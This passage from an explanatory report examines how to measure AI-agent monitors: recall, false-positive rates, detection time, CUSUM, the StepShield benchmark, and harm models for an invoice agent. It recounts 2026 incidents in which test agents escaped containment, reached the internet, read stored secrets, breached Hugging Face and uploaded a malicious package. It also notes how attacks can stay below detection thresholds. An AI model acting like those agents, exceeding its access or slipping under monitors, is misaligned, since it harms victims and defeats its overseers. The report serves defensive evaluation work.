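Arp and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on a separate validation set, as LumiMAS and Trajectory Guard did. This removes the error described above, but the threshold still suits only runs that resemble the validation set.

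Abbasi and colleagues showed that a properly chosen threshold can fail badly on unfamiliar work. They set their embedding detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data, then tested the detector on a kind of work left out of training. On banking runs, its AUROC was still 0.917, but it caught only 34.5% of attacks. On web tasks, its AUROC was 0.904, but its false-positive rate was 10.6%, compared with 0.1% on familiar work. The detector still ranked runs well in both cases, but all the scores had shifted. A company with 10,000 harmless runs a day would get about 1,060 false alerts at the web-task rate, instead of 10.

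### Figures to ask for

A company choosing a monitor for its agents should ask the vendor or researcher for:

- recall at a false-positive rate it can afford, with the threshold fixed before the test
- the counts behind both rates, since "90%" may mean 9 of 10 or 900 of 1,000
- the number of harmless test runs, where they came from, and how many of them looked suspicious
- the expected number of true and false alerts per 10,000 runs, at two or three plausible base rates
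- results on tasks, tools and dates that were absent from the training data
- recall for each type of attack, including attacks that change only one value, such as an account number
- the result of a simple rule or an isolation forest on the same runs.

To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless runs with no false alerts. One text-based detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested raised no false alerts on 825 harmless runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%. The detector's recall was 76%, so if one run in 1,000 is harmful, its precision could be as low as 16%.

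The company can measure the false-positive rate itself, even if it has no records of past fraud. If it runs the monitor silently on a month of invoices, nearly all of the 10,000 runs will be harmless, so the share that the monitor flags will be very close to the false-positive rate. Measuring recall takes more work because someone, preferably not the monitor's designer, has to stage attacks.

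## Measuring detection time

Recall, precision and AUROC are the same whether a monitor raises its alert during an attack or a week later, so speed needs a separate measure, usually mean time to detection (MTTD). MTTD is the average detection delay over the attacks that the monitor detected, where the delay is the time from the first harmful action to the first valid alert.

### Where the clock starts and stops

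Suppose the invoice agent's monitor receives its logs once an hour, as Uber's monitor does. The table shows what happens to the invoice with the hidden line over one day.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The invoice arrives |
| 14:00:00 | The agent reads it |
| 14:00:08 | The agent drafts a payment to the fraudster |
| 15:00:00 | The log reaches the monitor |
| 15:00:02 | The monitor raises an alert |
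| 16:30:00 | The clerk opens the alert |
| 16:40:00 | The clerk cancels the draft and suspends the agent |

The draft is the first harmful action, because reading invoices is the agent's job. The detection delay is therefore 59 minutes and 54 seconds. It would be five hours if measured from the invoice's arrival, or two seconds if measured from when the log reached the monitor. A vendor could truthfully advertise the two-second figure, but a company that used it as its MTTD would underestimate the delay by a factor of about 1,800.

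The measurement can also end at different points. The clerk acknowledges the alert 90 minutes after the monitor raises it and needs another ten minutes to contain the agent, so the containment time is about 100 minutes, much longer than the detection delay. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, uses time-to-contain as a measure for deployed agents. It recommends automatically pausing the agent's tools or switching the agent to a dry run when an anomaly is detected, while preserving the session for investigators. Containment could then take a second or two, even if the clerk was away.

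The survey also recommends logs with synchronised times. If the database's clock runs two minutes ahead of the monitor's, every delay calculated from their logs is wrong by two minutes, and a fast detection can appear to come before the attack.

The first harmful action is sometimes harder to identify than a draft to the wrong account. When an agent copies the supplier list one record at a time, its queries look like ordinary work at first but no longer do by the hundredth. One investigator might measure the delay from the first query and another from the twentieth, and that choice could easily change the result more than a better detector would. Before looking at the alerts, whoever runs the test should set a rule for when the delay begins.

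### Missed attacks disappear from the average

Suppose two detectors are tested on the same ten attacks. Detector A finds nine of them after 10 minutes each and the tenth after 600 minutes, so its mean time to detect (MTTD) is (9 × 10 + 600) / 10 = 69 minutes. Detector B finds the same nine just as quickly but never finds the tenth. Its MTTD is 10 minutes, because the mean includes only detected attacks. B looks almost seven times as fast, although A did at least as well on every attack.

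A company that replaced B with A would see its MTTD rise from 10 to 69 minutes and might think it had made a mistake. Raising the alert threshold can lower MTTD, because the monitor no longer detects the hardest attacks, which it used to find late, and they drop out of the average. As with recall, measuring detection time properly requires staged attacks.

The median limits the effect of a single slow detection, and is 10 minutes for both A and B. It can also include missed attacks as infinitely long delays, provided that the detector finds more than half of the attacks. But it does not reflect how long the slowest detections take. A detector that found six attacks after 10 minutes and missed the other four would have the same median as A.

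Reporting the share of all attacks detected by each of several deadlines is more informative. Within 15 minutes, A and B both detect 90%. Within ten hours, A detects 100% and B still 90%. The invoice agent has a natural deadline, because the clerk releases the drafts every evening. An alert the clerk reads an hour before the release is as good as one she reads three hours before, but an alert at midnight is too late to stop the payment.

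Researchers who test detectors on IT operations use a similar convention. According to Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues, detecting any point of a continuous anomaly with a relatively small delay counts as much as detecting every point. This suits engineers who need only one alert per fault, but it hides differences in speed between detectors that raise the alert within the permitted delay.

A survival curve shows all deadlines at once. It plots the share of attacks still undetected after each length of time, and it can include tests that stopped early. The standard calculation, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, comes from medical research:

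S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

The product runs over every time up to t at which the monitor detected an attack. Here dᵢ is the number of attacks detected at that time, and nᵢ is the number that were undetected and still under observation just before it.

Say the company stages ten frauds. The monitor detects four after 5 minutes and three after 20. A server restart ends one test after 10 minutes, before any alert, and the last two frauds remain undetected after an hour. At 5 minutes, the curve, which estimates the share of frauds still undetected, falls to 1 − 4/10 = 60%. By 20 minutes, five frauds are still under observation, and the monitor detects three of them, so the curve falls to 0.6 × (1 − 3/5) = 24%. Counting the interrupted test as a miss would give 30%, and leaving it out would give 22%.

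This calculation is valid only if tests stop early for reasons unrelated to how hard the attack is to detect, such as a server restart. If an attack ends because the fraudster has the money, it should stay on the curve as undetected. Otherwise the results would leave out the quickest attacks, just as MTTD leaves out misses.

### Trading speed against false alarms

A monitor can detect harm sooner by raising alerts on weaker evidence, and one that raises an alert at every step has a detection delay of zero. A mean time to detect (MTTD) is therefore meaningless without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

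CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a method that statisticians developed in the 1950s for factory quality control, makes it possible to calculate this trade-off. It adds up evidence over many steps, none of which need be conclusive. After each step t, it updates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[ p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ) ])

Here xₜ is what the monitor observes at step t, p₁ is the probability of that observation when the agent is doing harm, and p₀ is the probability when it is not. The monitor raises an alert once the total reaches a threshold h.

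Suppose a coding agent opens a file outside its project in 10% of harmless steps and 50% of harmful ones. Each step that opens such a file adds ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 1.61 to the total, and every other step subtracts 0.59. Because the total cannot fall below zero, a month of good behaviour cannot push it so low that a later attack takes longer to detect.

On harmless work, the average gap between false alarms is at least e to the power of h steps. To get no more than one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the company can set h to ln(10,000), or 9.2. Once harm begins, the total rises by an average amount that statisticians call the information per step and measure in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For the coding agent, this is 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59, or about 0.5 nats. Dividing the height of the threshold by the average rise gives the approximate delay:

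delay ≈ ln(steps between false alarms) / information per step

With 0.5 nats per step and one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the delay is 9.2 / 0.5, or about 18 steps.

Because the delay grows logarithmically as false alarms become rarer, cutting them a hundredfold, to one per million steps, raises the delay only from 18 steps to 28. Doubling the information per step halves the delay at any rate of false alarms. A company that wants faster detection may therefore gain more from logging the arguments of each tool call than from lowering the threshold.

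The invoice agent's runs have only three steps, so taking eighteen to detect a fraud is far too slow. A fraud that affects one invoice would be over long before the total reached the threshold. To trigger an alert by itself, a single draft would have to add 9.2 to the total, which requires evidence 10,000 times as common in frauds as in honest payments. A mismatch between the two account numbers might meet that standard, but an unusual duration would not. CUSUM is better suited to continuing harm, such as when a hijacked coding agent makes 400 calls or an agent's corrupted memory affects every run.

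The formula also assumes that steps are independent, but they seldom are. An agent that has opened one file outside its project often opens several more for the same harmless reason, so false alarms will be more frequent than the formula predicts. The company should check the threshold on a month of ordinary traces.

It probably does not know p₁ either, since it has few examples of harm. It can instead add up anomaly scores, subtracting at each step an allowance slightly above the average score of harmless steps. The total stays near zero in normal work and rises when scores stay high. But an attacker who keeps every step's score below the allowance will never trigger an alert.

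### StepShield and early false alarms

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures how promptly monitors detect harm by AI coding agents. Its dataset, published in January and later revised, contains 9,429 generated traces with an average of 12.7 steps. In each harmful trace, a label marks the step where the violation begins. The violations include leaking data, mining cryptocurrency and planting back doors. They follow 127 patterns, which the researchers drew from incidents they had observed, databases of attack techniques and public incident reports.

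The study defines three measures of timing. Let r be the step at which the violation begins and d the step of the detector's first alert.

- The early intervention rate is the share of detected harmful traces in which the first alert comes at the violation or within three steps after it, so that r ≤ d ≤ r + 3.
- The intervention gap is the average of d − r over the detected harmful traces.
- "Tokens saved" is the length of the trace from step d to the end, divided by its length from step r to the end. It leaves out traces in which the alert came before the violation.

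If the violation begins at step 6 of 10 and the alert comes at step 7, the detection counts as timely and the gap is one step. If all steps are equally long, the figure for tokens saved is 80%.

The intervention gap can mislead because early and late alerts cancel out. One alert five steps too early and another five steps too late average to zero, the same as two perfect detections. Tokens saved measures how much text the agent was stopped from writing, which is a poor guide to harm because the command that deletes a database may be the shortest step in the trace. The early intervention rate avoids both problems but, like MTTD, excludes missed attacks. Multiplying it by recall gives the share of all harmful traces that the detector caught in time.

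For the main test, Felicia and colleagues used 108 harmful traces and 108 harmless ones for the same tasks, all based on incident patterns not used to develop the detectors. They compared a set of 847 text-matching rules with language-model judges that read each trace step by step. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Detector | Recall | Timely share of detections | False-positive rate | Timely share of all harmful traces | Precision at an 8.1% base rate |
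|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 rules | 86% | 23% | 77.8% | 20% | 9% |
| Judge on GPT-4.1-mini | 95% | 89% | 5.6% | 85% | 60% |
| Judge on o4-mini | 88% | 97% | 0.9% | 85% | 90% |
| Judge on Claude Opus 4 | 93% | 93% | 5.6% | 86% | 59% |

The rules detected 86% of the harmful traces, but only 23% of those detections were timely, compared with 24% for alerts at random steps. More than three-quarters of the rules' first alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. If a rule flags a harmless file command at step 2 and the agent starts leaking passwords at step 7, ordinary recall counts this as a success because the trace was harmful and the detector flagged it. But an analyst would look at step 2, find nothing and probably dismiss the alert. The rules also flagged 84 of the 108 harmless traces, which confirms that most of their alerts had little to do with violations.

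Even the comparison with random timing may make the rules look better than they are. The 24% comes from dividing 3 by the average trace length of 12.7 steps, but the window covers four steps, because it includes the violation as well as the three steps after it. Dividing 4 by 12.7 gives about 31%, or slightly less because some windows run past the end of the trace.

However, the study scores only the first alert in each trace. A detector that raises a false alarm at step 2 and a correct one at step 7 gets no credit for the second, though an analyst who checked every alert would benefit from it. But because more than three-quarters of harmless traces triggered false alarms, few analysts would keep checking.

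Felicia and colleagues tested only one set of rules, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that all pattern-based monitors are unsuited to real-time oversight. Their rules look for suspicious text in code, but a rule that compared the two account numbers would raise its alert at the fraudulent draft and hardly ever before. Their claim that no existing method combines high recall, few false alarms and timely alerts is also hard to reconcile with the results for o4-mini. As a judge, o4-mini flagged only one of 108 harmless traces, although its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 5%.

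The 8.1% base rate comes from a larger test set, in which 639 of 7,935 traces are harmful. The researchers call this rate conservative, partly because agents fail more often in other safety benchmarks. But those benchmarks are designed to provoke failures, so their rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, as in the accounts department, the o4-mini judge's precision falls from about 90% to 9%, and the GPT-4.1-mini judge's falls from 60% to less than 2%.

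The judge also did much worse on another part of the data. On 1,278 traces, half of them harmful, the judge on GPT-4.1-mini had a recall of 62%, a timely share of 59% and a false-positive rate of 36.4%. The rules had a false-positive rate of 18.6%, far lower than in the main test. Felicia and colleagues explain that they had developed the rules on the same incident templates, which made the harmless traces too easy for the rules and too hard for the judge. This explains the rules' result well, but it cannot explain why the judge's recall fell from 95% to 62%, because recall does not depend on harmless traces. The 89% may therefore depend a good deal on the particular 216 traces used.

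On the larger set, the judge raised 34% of its first alerts within one step of the violation, 59% within three and 91% within ten. Since it detected 62% of the harmful traces overall, it caught about 21% of all harmful traces within one step, 37% within three and 56% within ten.

Timeliness was 49% when the violation came in the last quarter of the trace and 68% when it came in the first. The researchers suggest that the judge has less context after a late violation. A simpler reason could be that more harmless steps come before a late violation, giving the judge more chances to raise a false alarm first. The judge's timeliness was also lower in longer traces, at 47% for those of 15 or more steps and 71% for those of up to eight, but in a five-step trace almost any alert after the violation falls within three steps of it.

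Felicia and colleagues also tested a cheaper design, in which the rules decide the clear cases and pass about a quarter of the steps to the judge. Its timely share on the larger set was 41%, compared with 59% for the judge alone. Judging every step with GPT-4.1-mini costs $0.30 per 1,000 steps. If the invoice agent's steps cost the same, its 30,000 calls a month would cost $9, so the saving would hardly justify slower alerts.

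All of these results come from traces generated by GPT-4o and Claude 3. The researchers specified the length of each trace and, for the harmful ones, the violation and the step at which it should begin. This allows detection time to be measured from an exact starting point, which real incidents rarely have. It probably also makes the change more abrupt than in a real agent that gradually exceeds its authority. The researchers acknowledge that the recorded reasoning and outputs are cleaner than production logs.

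The label for the start of a violation also depends on human judgement. Annotators were instructed to mark an ambiguous step as harmless and, if a later step made the violation clear, to mark that later step as the start. A detector that correctly flagged the ambiguous step would then be scored as raising a false alarm rather than as detecting the violation early. Two annotators usually agreed about where a violation began, with a kappa of 0.82 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The paper is inconsistent about how many labels were checked. According to the main text, experts reviewed every trace, but according to an appendix, they reviewed those flagged by an automatic check and a fifth of the rest.

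Finally, the time that three steps take can vary. Felicia and colleagues chose that window as roughly the time a person or an automatic switch would need to stop the agent. The invoice agent makes three calls in nine seconds, which is enough time for a switch to stop it but not for the clerk to do so.

### Published claims of faster detection

To show that an autoencoder or reinforcement learning shortens mean time to detect (MTTD), a study would have to run the old and new systems on the same attacks, measure time from the first harmful action, keep the false-alarm rate equal and report the attacks each system missed. Several papers on network, cloud and software security report large gains in speed, but their figures don't measure MTTD. None of the systems in these papers monitored AI agents.

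Olayinka, Jeswani and Iloh (2025), in *Adaptive Cybersecurity Architecture for Digital Product Ecosystems Using Agentic AI*, used AI agents as defenders. In a 72-hour simulation of a cloud system, they staged misuse of software interfaces, intruders moving between machines and previously unknown types of attack. They report an average latency of 220 milliseconds for the agents, 540 for a central machine-learning system and 750 for a conventional firewall update.

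The paper measures the time between the system detecting the anomaly and taking action against it. The 220 milliseconds is therefore a response time and excludes the time before detection. If an intruder had been active for ten minutes before detection, responding 320 milliseconds sooner would shorten the whole episode by about 0.05%. The comparison is also uneven, because the paper describes the 540-millisecond system as "alerting" and the 220-millisecond one as "mitigation", which are different tasks.

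Attacks that a system never detects have no response time, so this measure excludes them, as MTTD does. The agents' recall was 87%, compared with 76% for the machine-learning baseline and 58% for fixed rules. That improvement probably matters more than a difference of milliseconds in response time, though Olayinka and colleagues do not say how many attacks the recall figures are based on. They also list "detection accuracy" of 89% for the agents and 64–79% for the older systems in their summary, but these are the F1 scores from an earlier table.

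Papers on reinforcement learning often report response or recovery times too. These measures are reasonable because the learned policy usually acts only after a detector has raised an alert. Such a policy cannot shorten the detection delay unless it also sets the threshold or decides what the detector examines.

*Adaptive Security Policy Management in Cloud Environments Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its best policy responded to incidents in 2 to 5 seconds, compared with 5 to 15 minutes for machine learning with human oversight. Most of that difference probably comes from removing human oversight. A fixed threshold that acted automatically would also respond in seconds, and the paper lists no response time for its only other baseline, a set of static policies. *AutoGuard* (Anugula, 2025) claims a 38% reduction in mean time to recovery in simulated software-deployment pipelines.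 Recovery time includes repairing the damage, so it could fall even if detection time stayed the same.

A significant difference in response time does not always mean better protection. In *Zero Trust-Enabled Adaptive Incident Response using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy with a single learned network differed from fixed rules by a statistically significant amount in MTTR (mean time to respond or recover) and operating cost, but not in how often attackers compromised machines or how often the defence succeeded. A more elaborate policy in the same study did best on the last two measures.

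Other papers do use the term MTTD. Pandey, Singh and Pathak (2026), in *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, report that it fell from 43 hours to less than 0.8 minutes, a factor of more than 3,000. They used an isolation forest and decision trees to score cloud sessions, without an autoencoder or reinforcement learning. The 43 hours include the time people spent sorting through alerts by hand, while the 0.8 minutes are the running time of an automated pipeline, so the two measurements end at different points.

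Pandey, Singh and Pathak could not have measured a true detection delay with their data. Each of the 8,500 synthetic records describes a single access event by eight features, such as the reputation of the network address and whether the login came at an unusual hour. None of the features records how long ago an attack began. The researchers also labelled the records by ranges of a risk score calculated from the same eight features, so the detectors partly learned the researchers' own formula. The detectors still missed about 16% of the attacks that imitated a user's normal behaviour, and an average detection time would exclude those misses.

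The closest match to the combination of methods described earlier is a system for medical devices on hospital networks. In *Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT*, Haider, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network on normal traffic and passed its reconstruction error to a classifier. They then used a reinforcement-learning policy to choose whether to allow the traffic, redirect it to a decoy or isolate the device. They report a mean time to detect (MTTD) of 2.3 seconds.

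Haider and colleagues calculated detection time by adding the networks' running times to the length of one window of traffic, rather than measuring it from the start of an attack. This assumes that the first window of every attack is enough to reveal it, which may be reasonable for a flood of traffic that begins at full strength, but not for an intruder who starts slowly. Their containment and recovery times are design targets. The classifier was more than 99% accurate on two public collections of recorded traffic, but only about half of what the policy sent to the decoy was an attack.

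## Whether faster detection reduces harm

A faster alert prevents harm only if it leaves time to stop the agent before it finishes. Suppose a hijacked invoice agent copies the company's 9,000 supplier records at 50 a second, which takes 180 seconds. If a monitor cuts detection time from 60 minutes to 20, the agent still copies every record. If the monitor raises an alert after 60 seconds and a switch cuts the agent off 30 seconds later, the agent copies only 4,500 records, half of the total.

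Let h be the harm per second, T the time the attack needs to finish, D the detection delay and C the containment time. Then

harm = h × min(T, D + C)

If the monitor misses an attack, D is infinite and the harm is hT. Unlike mean time to detection, average harm therefore includes missed attacks.

Saving a second in containment reduces harm as much as saving a second in detection. The clerk in the previous section took 100 minutes to act on an alert, more than 30 times as long as the copying took, so even an instant alert would have saved no records. In one industry survey, just over half of firms needed at least four hours to get from detection to remediation. If the agent keeps running until remediation, a faster detector helps these firms only against attacks that last more than four hours.

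### Single actions and slow misuse

Some harm happens all at once. If the invoice agent could release payments itself, a single tool call could send €4,200 to a fraudster, and an alert after that call would be too late. The company would have to check the call before it executes or make its effect reversible. The evening release makes the effect reversible, so an alert is early enough if the clerk reads it before the release.

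Earlier alerts help most with slow misuse. Suppose a corrupted memory makes the agent leak 9,000 records over 90 days, at 100 a day. Containing the leak after 20 days instead of 60 would keep 4,000 more records from leaking. But slow misuse can be hard to detect, because 100 records a day may look like ordinary work.

A company doesn't know in advance how long an attack will last. If harm grows at a steady rate, cutting the total time D + C from b to a saves on average

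h × ∫ₐᵇ P(T > t) dt

where P(T > t) is the share of attacks that would still be running after time t. If 90% of attacks finish within 20 minutes and the rest last more than an hour, cutting the total from 60 minutes to 20 prevents 40 minutes of harm in one attack out of ten. That averages four minutes per attack, a tenth of the apparent improvement.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

AI agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in several incidents in 2026. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme.

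| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal | Anthropic's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | July 11–13 | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | From April |
| What revealed it | Hugging Face's anomaly detection | OpenAI discovered it in August | Anthropic's review of old transcripts, July 23–24 |
| Developer linked it to its agents | July 20 | August | July 24 |
| Developer told the victim | July 20 | September 10 | July 27 |
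| Public disclosure | July 16 | September | July 30 |

Detection, attribution (working out whose agent it was), notification of the victim and containment happened at different times, and sometimes different organisations were responsible for each. A single detection time would leave out most of this. For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's detection delay could be about a day or more than eight days, depending on which alert is treated as the detection.

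### Alerts that did not stop the agents

OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking skills in a closed environment. On June 26, they gained administrator rights over an internal software server. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

After an outage, a second alert on July 5 led responders to discover that the agents had taken over the server. The responders took the server offline and blocked the route the agents had used. Tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had reached the internet again. They first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems on July 11, two weeks after the first alert.

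A faster detector would hardly have helped in the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI received its first alert in time to act but left the test running. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) gives the same interpretation. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

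The alert that finally led OpenAI to act came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when agents were attacking its own systems. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. An automatic stop within two hours of the alert would probably have prevented the agents from reading those secrets.

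OpenAI's alert came more than eight days after the agents gained access to Hugging Face's systems, and that access lasted only about 58 hours. Halving the delay to four days would not have reduced the harm to Hugging Face, just as cutting detection time from 60 minutes to 20 does not protect any supplier records.

The attack also partly died down on its own. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' transcripts at OpenAI on behalf of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. They estimate that about 700 agents took part. By the morning of July 12, many runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators the investigators identified. The agents had also found little that helped them cheat on the test, and activity against Hugging Face dropped.

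Hugging Face itself could have gained a lot from acting a day or two sooner. Its detector watched its own systems for intruders, which is network defence rather than a company's monitoring of the agents it runs. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's later report by the IT company noze, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts' severity was not raised as it should have been. Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access on July 13.

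The first day accounted for 60% of the roughly 12,700 actions recorded from July 11 to 13, so a stop at the end of that day could have prevented at most 40% of them. But that 40% included the download of private source code early on July 13, so the number of actions understates the harm an earlier stop would have prevented.

### Stopping an attack without knowing its source

Hugging Face cut off the attackers without knowing who they were. In its July 16 disclosure, it said it had not identified the language model behind the agents. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised its agents were responsible only after it asked for help revoking stolen credentials, which Hugging Face had already revoked because of the attack.

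Attribution mattered because a victim can only lock agents out of its own systems, while the company running them can stop them everywhere. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model behind the attack. On July 29, it shut down another version from the same model family that it had overlooked.

In a similar case from Anthropic, a Claude model being tested uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public registry for Python software, believing the registry was simulated. PyPI's automated security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it. If the installations came at a steady rate, removing the package after 15 minutes would have prevented about 11 of them.

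However, one of the 15 systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to reach more of the company's infrastructure. Removing the package could not undo the theft. The company could have replaced the credentials if it had known they were stolen, but Anthropic identified the incident only when it reviewed 141,006 old test runs in July.

### Telling the victim

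Notification lets the victim change passwords and close the security gap before someone else uses it, though it can't reverse the intrusion. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had noticed anything before Anthropic told them, three days after identifying the incidents.

In the Medicare case, notification took much longer. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* on September 24 that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. According to Information Age, OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12 but did not email the government until 29 days later, on September 10. Nobody in the government saw the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

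The 12-week delay probably did little damage this time. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's own review found no access to patient records, and the Prime Minister called the hack minor. If the files had contained passwords, the government would not have known to change them during those weeks.

In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the recommendations include a time limit for reporting harm caused by AI, although its length is still unclear. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which should help because fear of punishment gives companies a reason to report late.

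The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents happened in tests in which models were told to hack and some of the usual safeguards were switched off, so they are a poor guide to how often an invoice agent would break into anything. But any accounts department could fail to act on an alert or leave a warning unread in an inbox.

### What else decides the outcome

Permissions can matter more than the speed of the alert. Suppose the company limits the invoice agent to one supplier record per second. Copying all 9,000 records would then take 150 minutes, and an agent contained after 60 minutes would have copied 3,600. The slow monitor with the limit therefore protects 5,400 records, while the 90-second response without it protects 4,500. The limit also makes faster detection useful again, because containment after 20 minutes instead of 60 would protect another 2,400 records. A limit of one record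 per invoice would be tighter and would hardly affect the agent's work.

According to noze, one stolen credential gave the agents in the Hugging Face attack administrator access to several groups of servers, because somebody had assigned it broader permissions than it should have had.

The time staff spend checking false alerts can cancel out the gain from faster detection. Suppose a more sensitive threshold raises the real alert ten minutes earlier but puts 18 more false alerts ahead of it in the clerk's queue. Checking them at five minutes each takes her 90 minutes, so she opens the real alert 80 minutes later. Alerts raised at night or at weekends may wait longer. The intrusion at Hugging Face ran over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

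An automatic shutdown removes the wait for a person but risks stopping harmless work. As a compromise in its research, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. A response within an hour would have been soon enough to protect Hugging Face after an alert the day before, but too late to stop the copying of the supplier records, which took three minutes.

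How much a late response can repair depends on how reversible the action is. A company can cancel a draft or replace a stolen password, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer list to an outsider. It should therefore reserve its strictest limits and fastest automatic stops for irreversible actions.

### Limiting access or detecting faster

One argument for investing in faster detection is that limits on an agent's access can fail. OpenAI's test agents had no direct internet access, but they got out through previously unknown software flaws. Limits must also leave an agent enough access to do its job, and the agent can misuse that access. For example, an agent allowed to email suppliers can send them false information. Slow misuse within its permissions may continue for months if undetected.

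OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which reads agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. The claim comes from OpenAI's own review of an attack it already knew about, and it gives no false-alarm rate. METR and Redwood's investigators did not check OpenAI's report. A page also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff on duty on June 27 did not.

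The argument for limiting access first is that a limit works even if nobody notices the attack. It protects against harm that happens in seconds and attacks the monitor misses, and it creates no alerts for the clerk. Anthropic's incidents support this argument. The models reached real systems because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left internet access open, and Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

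For the invoice agent, the second argument is stronger. Its job is narrow, so tight limits barely interfere with it, and its worst failures take seconds. The limits also slow attacks down, which would make better detection more useful if it were added later. The argument is weaker for a coding assistant that needs broad access and may work for hours, because tight limits would make it much less useful and a monitor has time to intervene.

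Before buying a faster detector, a company can estimate how long the most damaging plausible attacks would take and run a drill to measure how long containment takes. If containment alone takes longer than the attack, a faster detector cannot reduce the harm, and the money should go towards limits or an automatic stop.

### A trial that would measure prevented harm

StepShield replays recorded attacks, which shows how soon a monitor raises an alert but not what staff do next. To measure prevented harm, a trial would have to include the staff who respond to alerts, their other work and the false alerts they receive.

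The group with twelve subsidiaries could run a trial. An independent team would stage attacks on the invoice agents, using invented supplier records and payments to a bank account the group controls. The attacks would include rapid copying, single fraudulent payments and slow leaks. Before the trial, the team would write down what counts as harm and when each attack begins. The clerks would know a trial was under way, but not which alerts belonged to it.

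Each week, every subsidiary would be randomly assigned the old or the new monitor, and either the existing permissions or tighter ones. This produces four combinations:

| | Existing permissions | Tighter permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | Current harm | Effect of limits alone |
| New monitor | Effect of faster detection alone | Effect of both |

The trial should assign whole weeks to each monitor rather than single attacks. If both monitors fed the same queue, false alerts from one would delay the clerk's response to the other's alerts, and the trial could not separate their effects. Slow leaks may last longer than a week, so they would require assignments of a month or more.

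The main result would be the average harm per staged attack, including missed attacks, measured in records copied or euros released. The team would also record the clerk's hours, late payments and wrongful shutdowns, because a monitor could prevent all harm by stopping all work. Detection delay and containment time would help explain the result but would not be used to judge success.

Suppose the company stops 60% of staged frauds before the money leaves with the old monitor and 80% with the new one. About 80 attacks with each monitor would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. One attack a week at each subsidiary would provide 168 attacks in 14 weeks. The company can use the same attacks to test whether the tighter permissions help, since half take place under each set of permissions. Testing whether faster detection helps more under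 the tighter permissions would take about four times as many attacks, for an effect of the same size. Each of these tests would need somewhat more attacks if results within a subsidiary resemble one another.

The staged attacks make true alerts more common, so clerks may respond faster than they would in an ordinary month. Keeping the attacks rare limits this problem but makes the trial longer. Behaviour that has adapted to a monitor may also evade it, so results from a fixed set of attacks may not apply to real attacks.
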